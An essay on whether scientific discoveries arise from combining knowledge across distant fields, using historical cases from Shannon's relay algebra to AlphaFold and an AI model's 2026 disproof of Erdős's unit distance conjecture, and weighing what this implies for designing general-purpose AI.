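Much stronger models have since replaced those in these tests, so the scores are little evidence of what AI can do now. The tests also supplied the possible sources in the prompt, whereas a scientist would want a model to recall a useful source that nobody had mentioned. A model could attempt this by comparing a problem with one field after another, which would take a person far too long. This would help the model as Gick and Holyoak's hint helped people, but nobody would need to know which field to suggest. But the search would also turn up many false matches, as GPT-4 did with the business cases, and someone would have to separate them from the good ones.

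## Historical discoveries that carried ideas between fields

Experiments on analogy are short, and the experimenters know the answers in advance. Real discoveries show how much people knew about each field before they connected them, and how much work remained afterwards. Of the five cases below, only AlphaFold clearly involved someone who already knew both fields in depth. In the others, people usually knew one field well and just enough of another to start.

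### Boolean algebra and relay circuits

A relay is an electrically operated switch. Telephone exchanges in the 1930s used large numbers of them, and engineers designed the circuits largely by trial and error. Claude Shannon, then a 21-year-old master's student at MIT, showed in *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits* (1937) how to design these circuits with algebra.

Shannon wrote 0 for a closed circuit, 1 for an open one, X + Y for two circuits in series and XY for two in parallel. The resulting rules match those of the logic that George Boole had devised in the nineteenth century, where 0 means false, 1 means true, + means "or" and multiplication means "and". Shannon could therefore take theorems straight from logic, such as:

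X + XY = X

The left side describes a contact X in series with a parallel pair, X and Y. Current flows if and only if X is closed, so X alone can replace the whole circuit. In a longer example, Shannon reduced a circuit from 13 contacts to 6.

Claude Shannon knew circuits well but logic only slightly. He had degrees in electrical engineering and mathematics, and according to *The Elegant Philosophy of Ones and Zeros* (Havey, 2022), he first met Boole's work in one elective philosophy class. At MIT he helped run a mechanical computer controlled by a complicated relay circuit. In an interview, *Profile of Claude Shannon* (Liversidge, 1987), he called the connection between logic and circuits "trivial" once you make it. He found it harder to work out how the algebra should represent the layout of the contacts, so he collected all the library books he could on symbolic logic.

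The philosopher Charles Peirce had noticed the connection in 1886 but took it no further, according to *Mathematical Theory of Claude Shannon* by Chiu, Lin and colleagues. The Japanese engineer Akira Nakashima studied existing relay designs and worked out an algebra identical to Boole's without knowing that Boole's existed, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Switching Theory/Relay Circuit Network Theory/Theory of Logical Mathematics*. Yamada's *History of Research on Switching Theory in Japan* (2004) reports that Nakashima gave a talk on his theory in September 1935, almost two years before Shannon submitted his thesis.

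Engineers adopted the new method gradually. Bullynck (2019), in *Switching the Engineer's Mind-Set to Boolean*, found that it worked in only a few situations at first, and that engineers had to combine it with other techniques and their own know-how.

### The DNA double helix

No single person had all the knowledge that went into the 1953 model of DNA. In Cambridge, James Watson had studied the genetics of viruses that infect bacteria, and Francis Crick was a physicist by training who was learning to work out protein structures using X-rays. In London, the chemist Rosalind Franklin and the physicist Maurice Wilkins were taking X-ray images of DNA.

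In 1951 Watson heard Franklin give a talk, took no notes, and misremembered how much water DNA contains. He and Crick then built a model with three chains and the phosphate groups on the inside. Franklin saw at once that it was wrong. Watson knew only enough about her field to begin a model, not to check it.

The successful model used several facts from other people. Crick inferred from the symmetry in Franklin's data that DNA has two chains running in opposite directions. He recognised the symmetry because he was working on a protein that shared it. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff had found that DNA contains equal amounts of the bases adenine and thymine, and of guanine and cytosine. Jerry Donohue, a chemist who shared an office with Watson and Crick, told them that textbooks showed some bases in the wrong form. Using the correct forms, Watson saw that adenine fits thymine and guanine fits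 cytosine, and that the two pairs have the same overall shape.

Cobb and Comfort used an overlooked letter and an unpublished news article to argue that Franklin was an equal member of the group of four who solved the structure of DNA (*What Rosalind Franklin truly contributed to the discovery*, 2023). In their view, she and Wilkins helped to define the question, supplied crucial data and verified the answer. *Nature* published the DNA model alongside two papers from the London researchers (*Cobb and Comfort on Rosalind Franklin's contributions*, Why Evolution Is True, 2023).

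This is a clear counterexample to the literal claim that combining distant knowledge requires one mind competent in every field involved. But the four had more in common than their job titles suggest, since three of them worked with X-ray images. They could also correct one another in conversation, not just exchange finished results.

### Computed tomography

Computed tomography, or CT, produces an image of a slice through the body from X-rays sent through it at many angles. Each beam reveals only the total absorption along its path:

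ln(I₀/I) = ∫ f ds

Here I₀ is the beam's intensity before it enters the body, I is its intensity afterwards, and f is the absorption at each point along the path. The problem is to find f everywhere from many such totals.

A grid of four squares shows how this can work. Suppose the top squares absorb a and b, and the bottom ones c and d. The beams give a + b = 3, a + c = 4, a + d = 3 and c + d = 5. The first and last totals cover the whole grid, so it absorbs 8. The first three totals add up to 10, which counts a three times and the other squares once. The extra 2 is therefore twice a, so a is 1, b is 2, c is 3 and d is 2.

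Johann Radon solved the general problem in 1917 as pure mathematics, and Allan Cormack encountered it in a hospital almost forty years later. In his Nobel lecture, *Early Two-Dimensional Reconstruction and Recent Topics Stemming from It*, Cormack (1979) explains that South African law required a physicist to supervise the use of radioactive isotopes. As the only nuclear physicist in Cape Town, he spent a day and a half a week at the hospital in the first half of 1956. He watched the staff plan radiotherapy with charts that treated the body as uniform, and realised that they needed a map of how strongly each part absorbed radiation.

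Cormack searched for an existing solution, found none and derived his own, working on it intermittently for several years. His first formula greatly amplified measurement errors, so he developed another. In 1963 he tested the new formula on a disc of aluminium and plastic, and a student wrote the computer program. The two papers he published drew "virtually no response", though a Swiss centre for avalanche research asked for a copy.

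Cormack did not learn about Radon until the early 1970s. He also discovered that statisticians had solved the same problem in 1936, and that researchers in radio astronomy, electron microscopy and optics had worked on it too. Researchers had worked out the same mathematics more than once because nobody had connected their fields. The information scientist Don Swanson later searched deliberately for such missed connections in medicine.

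Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI, built the first practical CT scanner without knowing about Cormack's work, according to the Lindau Nobel Mediatheque. Like Cormack, he was not a doctor, and he relied on radiologists to test the machine on patients. Cormack later told an audience that he knew "very little about medicine and physiology", according to the same source.

A colleague or an AI familiar with Radon's theorem could have saved Cormack a lot of work. But hospitals might not have had a scanner much sooner, since nobody built one from Cormack's solution after he published it.

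### Hopfield's memory network

Physicists model a magnetic material as many small magnets, called spins, that each point up or down. In a spin glass, some pairs of spins tend to point the same way and others opposite ways, in a random mixture, so the material has many stable arrangements. Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (2025) describes how this resembles simple models of the brain, in which each neuron either fires or does not, and makes others more or less likely to fire.

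In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield used this similarity to design a network that stores memories. It has the same form as a spin glass, as Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks' physics roots* explains. Its energy is:

E = −Σ J_ij s_i s_j

The sum covers every pair of neurons. Each s is +1 if the neuron fires and −1 if it does not, and J is the strength of the connection between the pair. If neurons change state only when doing so lowers the energy, the network eventually settles into a stable arrangement.

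Random connections would produce meaningless arrangements, so Hopfield had to choose connections that made the stable arrangements match the memories he wanted to store. Europhysics News explains that he used a rule, inspired by the psychologist Donald Hebb, that strengthens the connection between two neurons when they are in the same state in a stored memory.

Suppose four neurons store the pattern + + − −. The connection between two neurons is +1 if they match in this pattern and −1 if they differ. If the network starts from the faulty pattern + − − −, the second neuron receives a total input of (+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = 3. A positive total switches the neuron on, which restores the stored pattern and lowers the network's energy from 0 to −6.

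Hopfield had worked on biological problems for about a decade and attended meetings of neuroscientists, so he was not a complete outsider. He was still primarily a physicist, and Physics World's *John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton share the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics* mentions his critics among biologists. His network leaves out much biology. For example, it assumes that two neurons affect each other equally, which is rarely true in a brain.

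Deep knowledge of physics became more important after the initial connection. In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky used the theory of spin glasses to calculate how much such a network can remember, which they could not have done knowing only that spins resemble neurons. They found that a network of 1,000 neurons can reliably store only about 140 random patterns.

### AlphaFold

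AlphaFold's designers built knowledge from several fields into one specialist model. They used a clue from evolutionary biology about which parts of a protein touch. If a mutation changes one of two amino acids in contact, a change in the other often compensates, so the two tend to vary together across related proteins. Biologists had been using this clue since the 1990s. Structural biologists had also spent decades measuring protein structures and putting them in a public archive, which held about 170,000 by the time the team trained its model.

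Deep learning supplied a way to combine these data, but a standard network was not enough. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, John Jumper and colleagues described a network that repeatedly exchanges information between a table of related proteins and a table of pairs of amino acids. They also designed it around the geometry of real objects. If one amino acid is 5 ångströms from a second, and the second is 5 from a third, the first and third can be at most 10 apart. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.)

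An earlier version won an international prediction contest in 2018 but was not accurate enough for many uses, so the team redesigned it. In the next contest, in 2020, the new version's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the best rival. It still depended heavily on the evolutionary data, and its accuracy fell sharply when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare.

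Jumper, who led the team, had studied physics, worked on computer simulations of proteins and written a doctoral thesis on using machine learning to study protein folding. He is the best example here of one person with deep knowledge of both machine learning and proteins, although his team was also large and had varied expertise.

AlphaFold is strong evidence that a specialist model can use a connection between fields, but much weaker evidence that it can find one, because people chose the fields and designed the network to combine them before training began.

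### A discovery within condensed-matter physics

Some major discoveries depend mainly on going deeper into one field. When an electric current flows through a conductor in a magnetic field, a voltage appears across the conductor. Dividing this voltage by the current gives the Hall resistance. In 1980 Klaus von Klitzing found that in a very thin, cold layer of electrons it rises in exact steps:

R = h / (νe²)

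Here h is Planck's constant, e is the charge of an electron, and ν was always a whole number. Physicists could explain this by treating the electrons as independent of one another.

Two years later, Daniel Tsui, Horst Störmer and Arthur Gossard used very pure crystals, low temperatures and strong magnetic fields to find a step that explanation did not allow, at ν = 1/3, or about 77,400 ohms. Robert Laughlin explained this fractional quantum Hall effect in 1983 by showing that electrons could form a collective fluid in which disturbances behave like particles with a third of an electron's charge.

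All of them worked on the physics of solids. Laughlin borrowed from neighbouring subjects. His equation resembled one for liquid helium, and he analysed it by comparing it to a plasma, a gas of charged particles. If fields are divided finely enough, this is recombination, but it involved no distant field. The discovery therefore counts against the claim that every breakthrough requires distant knowledge.

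### Shannon's algebra for genetics

After Shannon's success with relays, his mentor Vannevar Bush suggested he try to devise an algebra for genetics. Bush wrote that Shannon did not know what the field's words meant when he started. Barbara Burks, a researcher at the Cold Spring Harbor laboratories, found that Shannon's draft mostly reproduced known results by a new method. He spent the summer of 1939 working with her and completed a doctoral thesis on the subject in 1940.

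The mathematics was sound and included a formula for how the distribution of three linked genes changes over any number of generations of random mating. Chiu and colleagues report that modern geneticists considered the formula original and thought that nobody else found it until five to ten years later.

But geneticists did not use Shannon's method. *Information Theory, Living Systems, and Communication Engineering* suggests this may have been because he never published the thesis. Chiu and colleagues doubt that publication would have made much difference. Few geneticists were comfortable with such abstract mathematics, few mathematicians cared about genetics, and Shannon had moved on to other problems. Burks had warned that scientists rarely take up an unfamiliar method unless its inventor keeps developing it.

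Shannon began both his relay work and his genetics thesis with limited knowledge of one of the fields involved. But with relays, he had a practical problem to solve and colleagues who could see the value of a solution. An AI that proposed a correct but unfamiliar method might meet the same indifference as his genetics thesis, unless it could also apply the method to problems people in the field already cared about.

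### How much people knew

The five successful cases differ considerably in how much anyone knew about both sides:

| Discovery | Knowledge of both fields | What linked the fields | Main work that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay algebra | Shannon knew circuits well and had taken one logic class | A job with a relay-controlled machine | Representing circuits and simplifying them |
| DNA | Each person knew part of what the model needed | Talks, shared data and a shared office | Building and checking a model |
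| CT | Cormack knew physics but little medicine | A part-time hospital job | Solving the equations and building a scanner |
| Memory network | Hopfield knew physics in depth and some biology | Years of contact with biologists | Choosing connections and finding the network's limits |
| AlphaFold | Jumper knew machine learning and proteins in depth | A team assembled for the problem | Designing and training the network |

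Only Jumper clearly had deep knowledge of both fields, though Hopfield partly did. Shannon and Cormack needed to know very little about the second field to see a useful problem or connection. This supports the view that recognising a connection takes much less competence than producing the knowledge on either side of it.

These discoveries also depended on people's ability to learn, not only on what they knew at the start. Shannon could read up on logic once he saw that he needed it, and Cormack could watch an unfamiliar procedure and turn it into mathematics. A model that predicts only protein structures can do neither. These cases therefore favour systems that can learn a new field when necessary, as Goldfeder and colleagues propose, more than systems that start with deep knowledge of every field.

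Chance also played a large role. Cormack might never have thought about radiotherapy if the hospital's previous physicist had stayed. A broad AI could compare fields without waiting for such an accident, but so could a person or program whose job is to pass problems between specialists.

### Why famous cases are a poor sample

These cases can refute the claim that every discovery needs one mind with deep knowledge of both fields, but they cannot show how often such a mind would have helped, because historians write mostly about successes. A longer list, such as the philosopher Paul Thagard's catalogue of discoveries and inventions, reduces cherry-picking but still leaves out most failures. Shannon's genetics thesis is an exception, a failure that historians examined only because he became famous for other work.

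Scientists' memories also make discoveries seem simpler than they were. Charles Vest, a former president of MIT, recalled Shannon saying that the link between relays and logic dawned on him one night. But in his interview with Liversidge, Shannon described an initial insight, then time in the library writing equations, then more insights. Watson's memoir, *The Double Helix*, implied that Franklin could not interpret her own data, but the documents that Cobb and Comfort studied contradict this.

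A better sample would start with attempts to carry an idea into other fields, whether or not they worked. Shannon's later theory of information, published in 1948, could provide such a sample. By the early 1950s, according to the encyclopedia biography *Shannon, Claude Elwood*, researchers in most disciplines were presenting "applications" of it. Some did little more than reuse its formula, and Henry Quastler and Sidney Dancoff estimated that a human being contains about 2 × 10²⁸ bits of information. In 1956 Shannon complained that people had exaggerated the theory's importance. Some later uses, such as in the analysis of DNA sequences, proved valuable. Tracing all these early attempts would give a much better idea of how often distant connections succeed than studying only the famous ones.

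## Does "recombination" explain discovery or only redescribe it?

Shannon's genetics thesis joined two distant fields as thoroughly as his relay algebra did, but only the relay algebra changed how people worked. Calling both recombination therefore doesn't explain why only one succeeded. A critic can go further and argue that every idea combines earlier ones under some description, just as every new sentence combines existing words, so the claim that discoveries recombine existing knowledge rules nothing out.

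The cognitive scientist Mark Turner argues in his theory of "blending" that almost all ideas are blends of other ideas. Punishment, for instance, blends the idea of someone doing wrong with the idea of that person later being penalized. A Scientific American reviewer granted that this might be so, but asked how anyone could know. If punishment counts as a blend, it is hard to think of an idea that doesn't.

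Combination is just as common in everyday speech. Thagard's *Coherent and Creative Conceptual Combinations* (1997) lists "blue car" and "cooked carrots" as conceptual combinations alongside "bacterial infection" and "natural selection". So the fact that someone combined two concepts can't by itself explain why natural selection is a great idea.

### One discovery, near and far

The claim that discoveries join *distant* knowledge does rule something out, since some combinations join closely related knowledge. But whether a discovery counts as near or far can depend on what an analyst treats as a component, as with halicin and Turing's paper on computable numbers.

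Turing's "On Computable Numbers" is a near or far combination depending on what counts as a component. Judged by the works it cites, it is a near combination, because they all come from mathematics and logic. The words "computable" and "numbers" in its title are also close, since both belong to arithmetic. Judged by its concepts, it is a far combination, because Turing answered a question about the limits of formal logic by analysing how a person calculates with pencil and paper.

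Anyone who chooses the component after learning which discoveries succeeded can therefore make many of them look like evidence that distance is valuable.

### Thagard's 200 cases

Thagard tested the broader claim, that discoveries are combinations of some kind, in a chapter of *The cognitive science of science*. He tried to break down each of 100 breakthrough discoveries and 100 historic inventions into the mental representations it combined, such as verbal concepts or images. According to *Scientific Creativity* (2021), by the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, Thagard succeeded in all 200 cases. About a quarter of the discoveries also depended significantly on chance.

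Finding combination in all 200 cases could be good evidence for the claim, because there are rival accounts of where new concepts come from. Thagard's 1984 paper, *Conceptual Combination and Scientific Discovery*, had argued that they can come from combining old ones, and need not come from definitions or directly from experience. If many discoveries involved no combination, a list of 200 should include a few. If Thagard had drawn the cases at random, finding no exceptions would make it unlikely that more than about 1.5 per cent of all such discoveries and inventions are exceptions.

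That calculation assumes that a coder could recognise an exception. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 when he noticed a screen glowing near an electrical discharge tube he was experimenting with. This looks like a new observation rather than a combination, but a coder could say that Röntgen combined the concept of a ray with that of something unknown, which is what the "X" stood for. If descriptions like this are acceptable, the score is certain before coding begins, because every discovery will count as a combination.

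The 200 cases were also all successes. Suppose one new idea in 100 succeeds. If all successes and failures are combinations, learning that an idea is a combination leaves its chance at 1 per cent. If 60 per cent of successes join distant fields but only 20 per cent of failures do, learning that an idea joins distant fields raises its chance to about 3 per cent. Even a perfect catalogue of successes could supply only the 60 per cent figure.

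### Selection, new rules and new facts

Poincaré, whom people often cite in support of recombination, thought combining was the easy part. In a passage reproduced in Bayesian Spectacles' *Henri Poincaré*, he argued that "invention is discernment, choice", because anyone could make new combinations of mathematical objects, but these would be infinite in number and mostly without interest.

He then qualified even this, writing that useless combinations hardly ever reach the inventor's mind (reprinted in The Marginalian, 2012). He compared the inventor to an examiner who sees only candidates who have passed an earlier exam. On this view, most of the selection happens before the inventor is aware of any options. A theory of discovery would have to explain how that selection works, and calling discovery "recombination" does not explain it.

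The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the introduction to her book *The Creative Mind*, objects that combination is only one of three kinds of creativity:

- Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as in the comparison of an atom to the solar system.
- Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an existing style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space. A chess player who finds a new line of play is exploring the space that the rules allow.
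- Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space, so that people can think things they previously could not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) gives two of Boden's scientific examples of transformation. Nikolai Lobachevsky and other mathematicians created non-Euclidean geometry by dropping Euclid's fifth axiom, which concerns parallel lines. August Kekulé found the ring structure of benzene by giving up the assumption that a molecule must form an open chain. In both cases the decisive step seems to have been removing a rule that came from the discoverer's own field.

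Simonton replies that transformational discoveries, such as special relativity, still combine representations. One could similarly describe Lobachevsky as combining Euclid's other axioms with the denial of the fifth. But this treats "not" as a component, which would make every change of mind a combination. With combination defined this broadly, the claim that all discovery is combination survives but becomes less informative.

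Some discoveries also add a fact that nobody knew before. Alexander Fleming found that a mould contaminating one of his bacterial cultures was killing the bacteria. Karl Jansky, working on a radio antenna for Bell Telephone Laboratories, detected radio waves from the centre of the Milky Way. The scarcity of new codes on US patents suggests that such additions may be rare, but later combinations depend on them. For example, any combination involving penicillin depended on Fleming's observation.

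### Arthur's account of invention

The economist Brian Arthur defends combination but also allows for new facts. In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), he describes each technology as a combination of parts that are themselves technologies, and argues that every technology uses some natural effect. Newly discovered effects give inventors new material, and existing technologies, such as telescopes, help people find more effects.

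Arthur's earlier article, *The structure of invention* (2007), describes how inventors work. An inventor may start from a need, or from an effect, usually newly discovered, that suggests a use. Either way, the inventor then has to create suitable working parts, which raise problems of their own. Solving those may raise further problems, and the process repeats until each problem is one that people can physically deal with. The work is usually long and partly experimental. Arthur's account is more informative than saying that inventions are combinations, because it describes what inventors have to do. Much of that work may not involve a distant field.

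*The Nature of Technology* also describes a simulation that Arthur built with the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak. Their program began with a simple logic gate and wired parts together at random. When a circuit met one of the needs on a list, the program kept it, and later circuits could use it as a part. Eventually the program produced circuits that add two eight-bit numbers. There are more than 10^177,000 ways to assign nine-bit outputs to the 16-bit inputs of such a circuit, so a blind search would have been hopeless. The program succeeded because the list included easier needs, whose solutions became parts for the harder ones.

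This is a real explanation, but combination is only one part of it. The program also needed a test for every circuit and a series of intermediate goals. Distant knowledge contributed nothing, since every part was made of logic gates.

### Simonton's account of variation and selection

Simonton concedes much of the triviality charge. He writes that the combinatorial description of scientific creativity is "usually insufficiently formulated" to count as a precise explanation. He tries to repair it by giving each potential solution three values between 0 and 1. The first, p, is the probability that the idea occurs to the scientist at the start. The second, u, is how useful it turns out to be, and the third, v, is how much the scientist already knew about its usefulness. The idea's creativity is:

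c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

An idea with p = 0.2, u = 0.8 and v = 0.5 scores 0.32. A routine calculation scores 0, because it comes to mind immediately and the scientist knows it will work. A perpetual motion machine also scores 0, however ingenious, because it is useless. Fleming's discovery scores close to 1, because he had no reason to put mould on his cultures and no way of knowing what it would do.

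When v is low, scientists can't tell good ideas from bad ones in advance, so they have to produce ideas and test them. The psychologist Donald Campbell called this "blind variation and selective retention" in 1960. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simonton at first modelled the process on Darwinian evolution but later withdrew the comparison as misleading. He now stresses that blindness is a matter of degree, ranging from almost none when someone solves a quadratic equation with the standard formula to almost total when someone's mind is wandering.

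Simonton's account makes testable predictions. Because the formula multiplies its terms, most ideas should score near zero and a few should score very high. Scientists who want more highly creative ideas should also have to produce more poor ones. But a scientist can't use the formula to choose which idea to try next, because u becomes known only after the test. Simonton lists dozens of ways to produce ideas, from analogy to tinkering, and says it is hard to know beforehand which will work best on a given problem.

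Distance between fields doesn't appear in the formula either. An idea from a scientist's own field can be very unlikely to occur to anyone. Simonton thinks scientists use ideas from outside their domain much less than artists do, and remarks that Einstein would seldom have had occasion to put ideas from outside physics into his theories. He does mention exceptions, such as Galileo, who had trained in the visual arts and recognised from the pattern of light and dark on the moon that it had mountains, which other astronomers had missed.

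So one of the strongest defenders of combination gives little support to the claim that discoveries usually join distant fields. He also considers only how individual scientists think and sets aside laboratory meetings and other group work, so he offers no evidence on whether a team could make the same combinations.

### Three conditions for an explanation

Distant recombination would help explain discovery if people could use it to identify in advance which ideas were worth trying. To show that they can, researchers would have to measure distance before they knew the outcome, count failures as well as successes, and predict which combinations would succeed. The table compares several studies on these three conditions.

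| Study | Distance measured first | Failures counted | Success predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thagard's 200 cases | No | No | No |
| Uzzi and colleagues on journal pairs | Yes | Published papers only | Group averages |
| Shi and Evans on surprising papers | Yes | Published papers only | Group averages |
| Wang and colleagues on new journal pairs | Partly | Published papers only | Group averages |
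| Jeppesen and Lakhani on InnoCentive | No | Yes, among entrants | Group averages |
| Franke and colleagues on safety gear | Yes | Yes | Group averages, for novelty |

Citation studies meet the first condition fairly well, because they can calculate distance without using later citations. Fleming's study of patents also meets it, since he measured familiarity from earlier patents. The study by Wang and colleagues meets it only partly, because they counted a new pair of journals only if later papers reused it. The InnoCentive survey fails it, because entrants rated their own distance from the problem after the contest.

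Databases of papers and patents include thousands of works that nobody cites, but not the projects that ended before publication. Failures are easier to count in contests and experiments. Franke, Poetz and Schreier collected poor ideas as well as good ones from their carpenters, roofers and skaters, and knew beforehand which participants were outsiders to each product. But they measured how novel and usable the ideas seemed, not whether any became a successful product. The medical grant competition that Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues studied also included proposals that evaluators disliked, but a low score does not mean that the research would have failed.

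Prediction is the hardest condition to meet. Shi and Evans's model predicts which combinations will appear but not which will succeed, and about half of even the most surprising papers are not hits. Averages like these might help a funder who supports hundreds of projects, but they would be much less useful to a scientist choosing between two.

The search that found halicin comes closer to meeting this condition. The MIT team's network predicted which molecules would stop bacteria from growing, and laboratory tests could then check those predictions. But the network based them on the molecules' chemical structure. The distance between diabetes drugs and antibiotics played no part, though it is why the discovery looks like a distant combination in hindsight.

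### What follows for the design of AI

If "recombination" only redescribes discovery, then any system that discovers something counts as recombining knowledge, including a specialist model that proposes new molecules by rearranging familiar chemical groups. Recombination would then imply nothing about how an AI should be designed, and so would give no reason to prefer a general system.

The three-step argument for general AI starts from a more specific claim, that high-impact work often joins *distant* knowledge. The citation and patent studies test that claim, and some support it. Thagard's result of 200 out of 200 does not support it, because it covers combinations of every kind. For example, the discovery of the fractional quantum Hall effect would count as a combination in Thagard's broad sense, although it involved no distant field.

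The objections about selection bear more directly on what an AI would need. Boden thinks people need a rich store of knowledge to make a good combination, and even to appreciate one. One of her examples is a cartoon of Ken Livingstone, then mayor of London, as a newt. To get the joke, people have to know about politics, animals and Livingstone's fondness for newts. If judging scientific ideas is like this, an AI with broad knowledge has an advantage.

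Breadth matters less when people can state exactly what counts as success. Boden describes programs that make random changes to their own rules to produce new kinds of image. Changing the rules is relatively easy, but a person has to pick the best images in each generation, because nobody can state the aesthetic criteria clearly enough for the program to apply them. In better-defined tasks, such as finding leaks in oil pipelines, a program can do the selecting itself. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, says AI can in principle model all three of her kinds of creativity.

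Whether a system must be general therefore depends partly on how people can test its suggestions. If a narrow model proposes an antibiotic, researchers can test in a laboratory whether it kills the bacteria. A proposed link between two theories may have no comparable test, and judging whether it is worth pursuing could require some understanding of both.

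## General-purpose AI models that connect distant fields

General-purpose AI models should be well placed to notice links that specialists miss. In August 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast why they hadn't. The models had memorised almost everything people have written down, he said, but had not made one new connection that led to a discovery. He added that a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would surely notice that two known facts about a symptom pointed to a cure.

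Patel's guest was Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries. He thought the models had enough knowledge, at least for biology, but not quite enough skill to put the facts together. *Dwarkesh's Question*, a February 2025 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, reported that Patel had still heard no good answers.

The writer Gwern Branwen offered one explanation later that year in *LLM Daydreaming*. Researchers' minds keep working in the background and occasionally produce a connection between things they weren't thinking about. A language model works only when someone prompts it, so it never looks for links that nobody has thought to ask about. Branwen suggested a second reason, that models can't learn from their own work because their parameters stay fixed after training.

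Branwen sketched a "daydreaming" program to illustrate the first idea. It would pick two concepts at random from a store, have one model look for a link between them, and have a second model judge the result. Good links would be added to the store for further combinations. The search would be expensive, since a million concepts form about 500 billion pairs, and checking each pair once at one cent would cost $5 billion. The program would also need a reliable judge, and GPT-4 accepted many superficial matches in the business-case experiment.

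The best-documented reply to Patel came in May 2026, from a model that was not daydreaming. Somebody had asked it a specific question.

### The unit distance problem

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points placed one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because most points have four nearest neighbours and each pair involves two points.

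Erdős found that the same grid has more pairs of points exactly 1 unit apart at a different scale. In a large grid with a spacing of 1, a typical point has 12 others exactly 5 units away. Four of them are straight across or up and down, and the other eight are three steps one way and four the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². If the grid shrinks to a fifth of its size, these distances become 1, so there are about 6n such pairs.

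The Gaussian integers show how to find even better distances. These are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Each one corresponds to the grid point (a, b), whose squared distance from the centre is:

a² + b² = (a + bi)(a − bi)

Some ordinary prime numbers split into two factors of this kind. For example, 5 is (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 is (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). To find points at a squared distance of 65, which is 5 × 13, we can take one factor from each pair:

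(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i

(2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i

Both points are √65 from the centre. Each additional prime that splits doubles the number of choices, but Erdős had to use larger and larger primes, which lengthen the distance and so require a bigger grid. The best balance gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same was true of any arrangement. Nobody had proved this, and the best upper limit, from 1984, was proportional to n^(4/3).

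### From one grid to a tower of number fields

The Gaussian integers belong to a number field, a system that extends the ordinary fractions by adding the solutions of certain equations. A field's degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its numbers. The Gaussian field has degree 2, and OpenAI's model replaced it with a sequence of fields of increasing degree.

Nine mathematicians checked the proof, simplified it and added their own reflections in a companion paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They explain that a field of higher degree gives more choices from the same prime. In a suitable field of degree 200, the prime 101 splits into 100 pairs of factors instead of one, so it supplies 100 separate choices. To get that many, Erdős's method would have needed either 100 different primes, some of them above 1,000,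 or high powers of smaller ones.

The numbers in such a field form a grid-like lattice in a space with many dimensions. The proof takes the lattice points in a limited region and projects them onto a plane. It uses a special type of field, in which any number whose projection is exactly 1 from the centre also has size 1 in all its other coordinates. Without this property, two points could be one unit apart in the plane but so far apart in the full space that the region would not contain both.

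The construction could still fail in two ways. First, the factors in these fields are often "ideals", which stand in for numbers that may not exist. Mathematicians sort ideals into classes, and dividing one ideal by another from the same class gives something that corresponds to an actual number in the field. If a million combinations of factors fall into 1,000 classes, at least one class contains 1,000 or more of them. The method works if the number of combinations grows faster than the number of classes. Second, the lattice could become so sparse that the region holds too few points. A quantity called the discriminant controls both the number of classes and the sparsity of the lattice, so it must not grow too fast.

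A class field tower is a sequence of number fields, each containing the one before. In the 1960s Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed that some towers never end, even though the discriminant grows only exponentially with the degree. Later mathematicians showed how to build towers in which chosen primes also split completely at every level.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is enough. Suppose each step up in degree multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the number of unit-distance neighbours per point by 1.1. After f steps there are n = 1,000^f points, each with about 1.1^f neighbours. Since 1.1 is about 1,000^0.0138, the number of pairs is roughly n^1.0138. Any fixed multiplier above 1 for the neighbours would give at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for some fixed δ > 0, which Erdős thought impossible.

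OpenAI's proof didn't give a value for δ, but the simplified version in the companion paper gives about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin (2026) tightened every step and raised δ to 0.014 in *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem*. The gain still grows very slowly, since n^0.014 reaches 2 only when n is about 3 × 10²¹.

### Why people had missed it

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, argues in the companion paper that finding the construction required an unlikely coincidence. A good mathematician had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős always said was true, and think it worth extending the grid to other number fields. That person also had to know enough class field theory to see that existing results would complete the argument. Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal partly for work in combinatorics, had thought a little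 about the problem but never considered looking for a counterexample.

The number theorist Jacob Tsimerman got closer. He looked for a counterexample using number fields of limited degree and thought of letting the degree increase, but he found the idea daunting because there were so many quantities to balance and such attempts often fail. Will Sawin identifies another deterrent. If you choose one field and let the region grow, as Erdős did, you get the same bound whichever field you use, so nothing suggests that richer fields will help. The bound improves only when the region stays the same size and the degree grows.

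Lack of knowledge from a distant field was therefore only one of several obstacles, and it wasn't what stopped Tsimerman. The model's persistence and its pursuit of a result that contradicted prevailing opinion may have mattered as much as its breadth of knowledge. Arul Shankar, who read its working, reports that it spent most of its effort looking for counterexamples. It went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics until it reached the crucial one, and then worked methodically.

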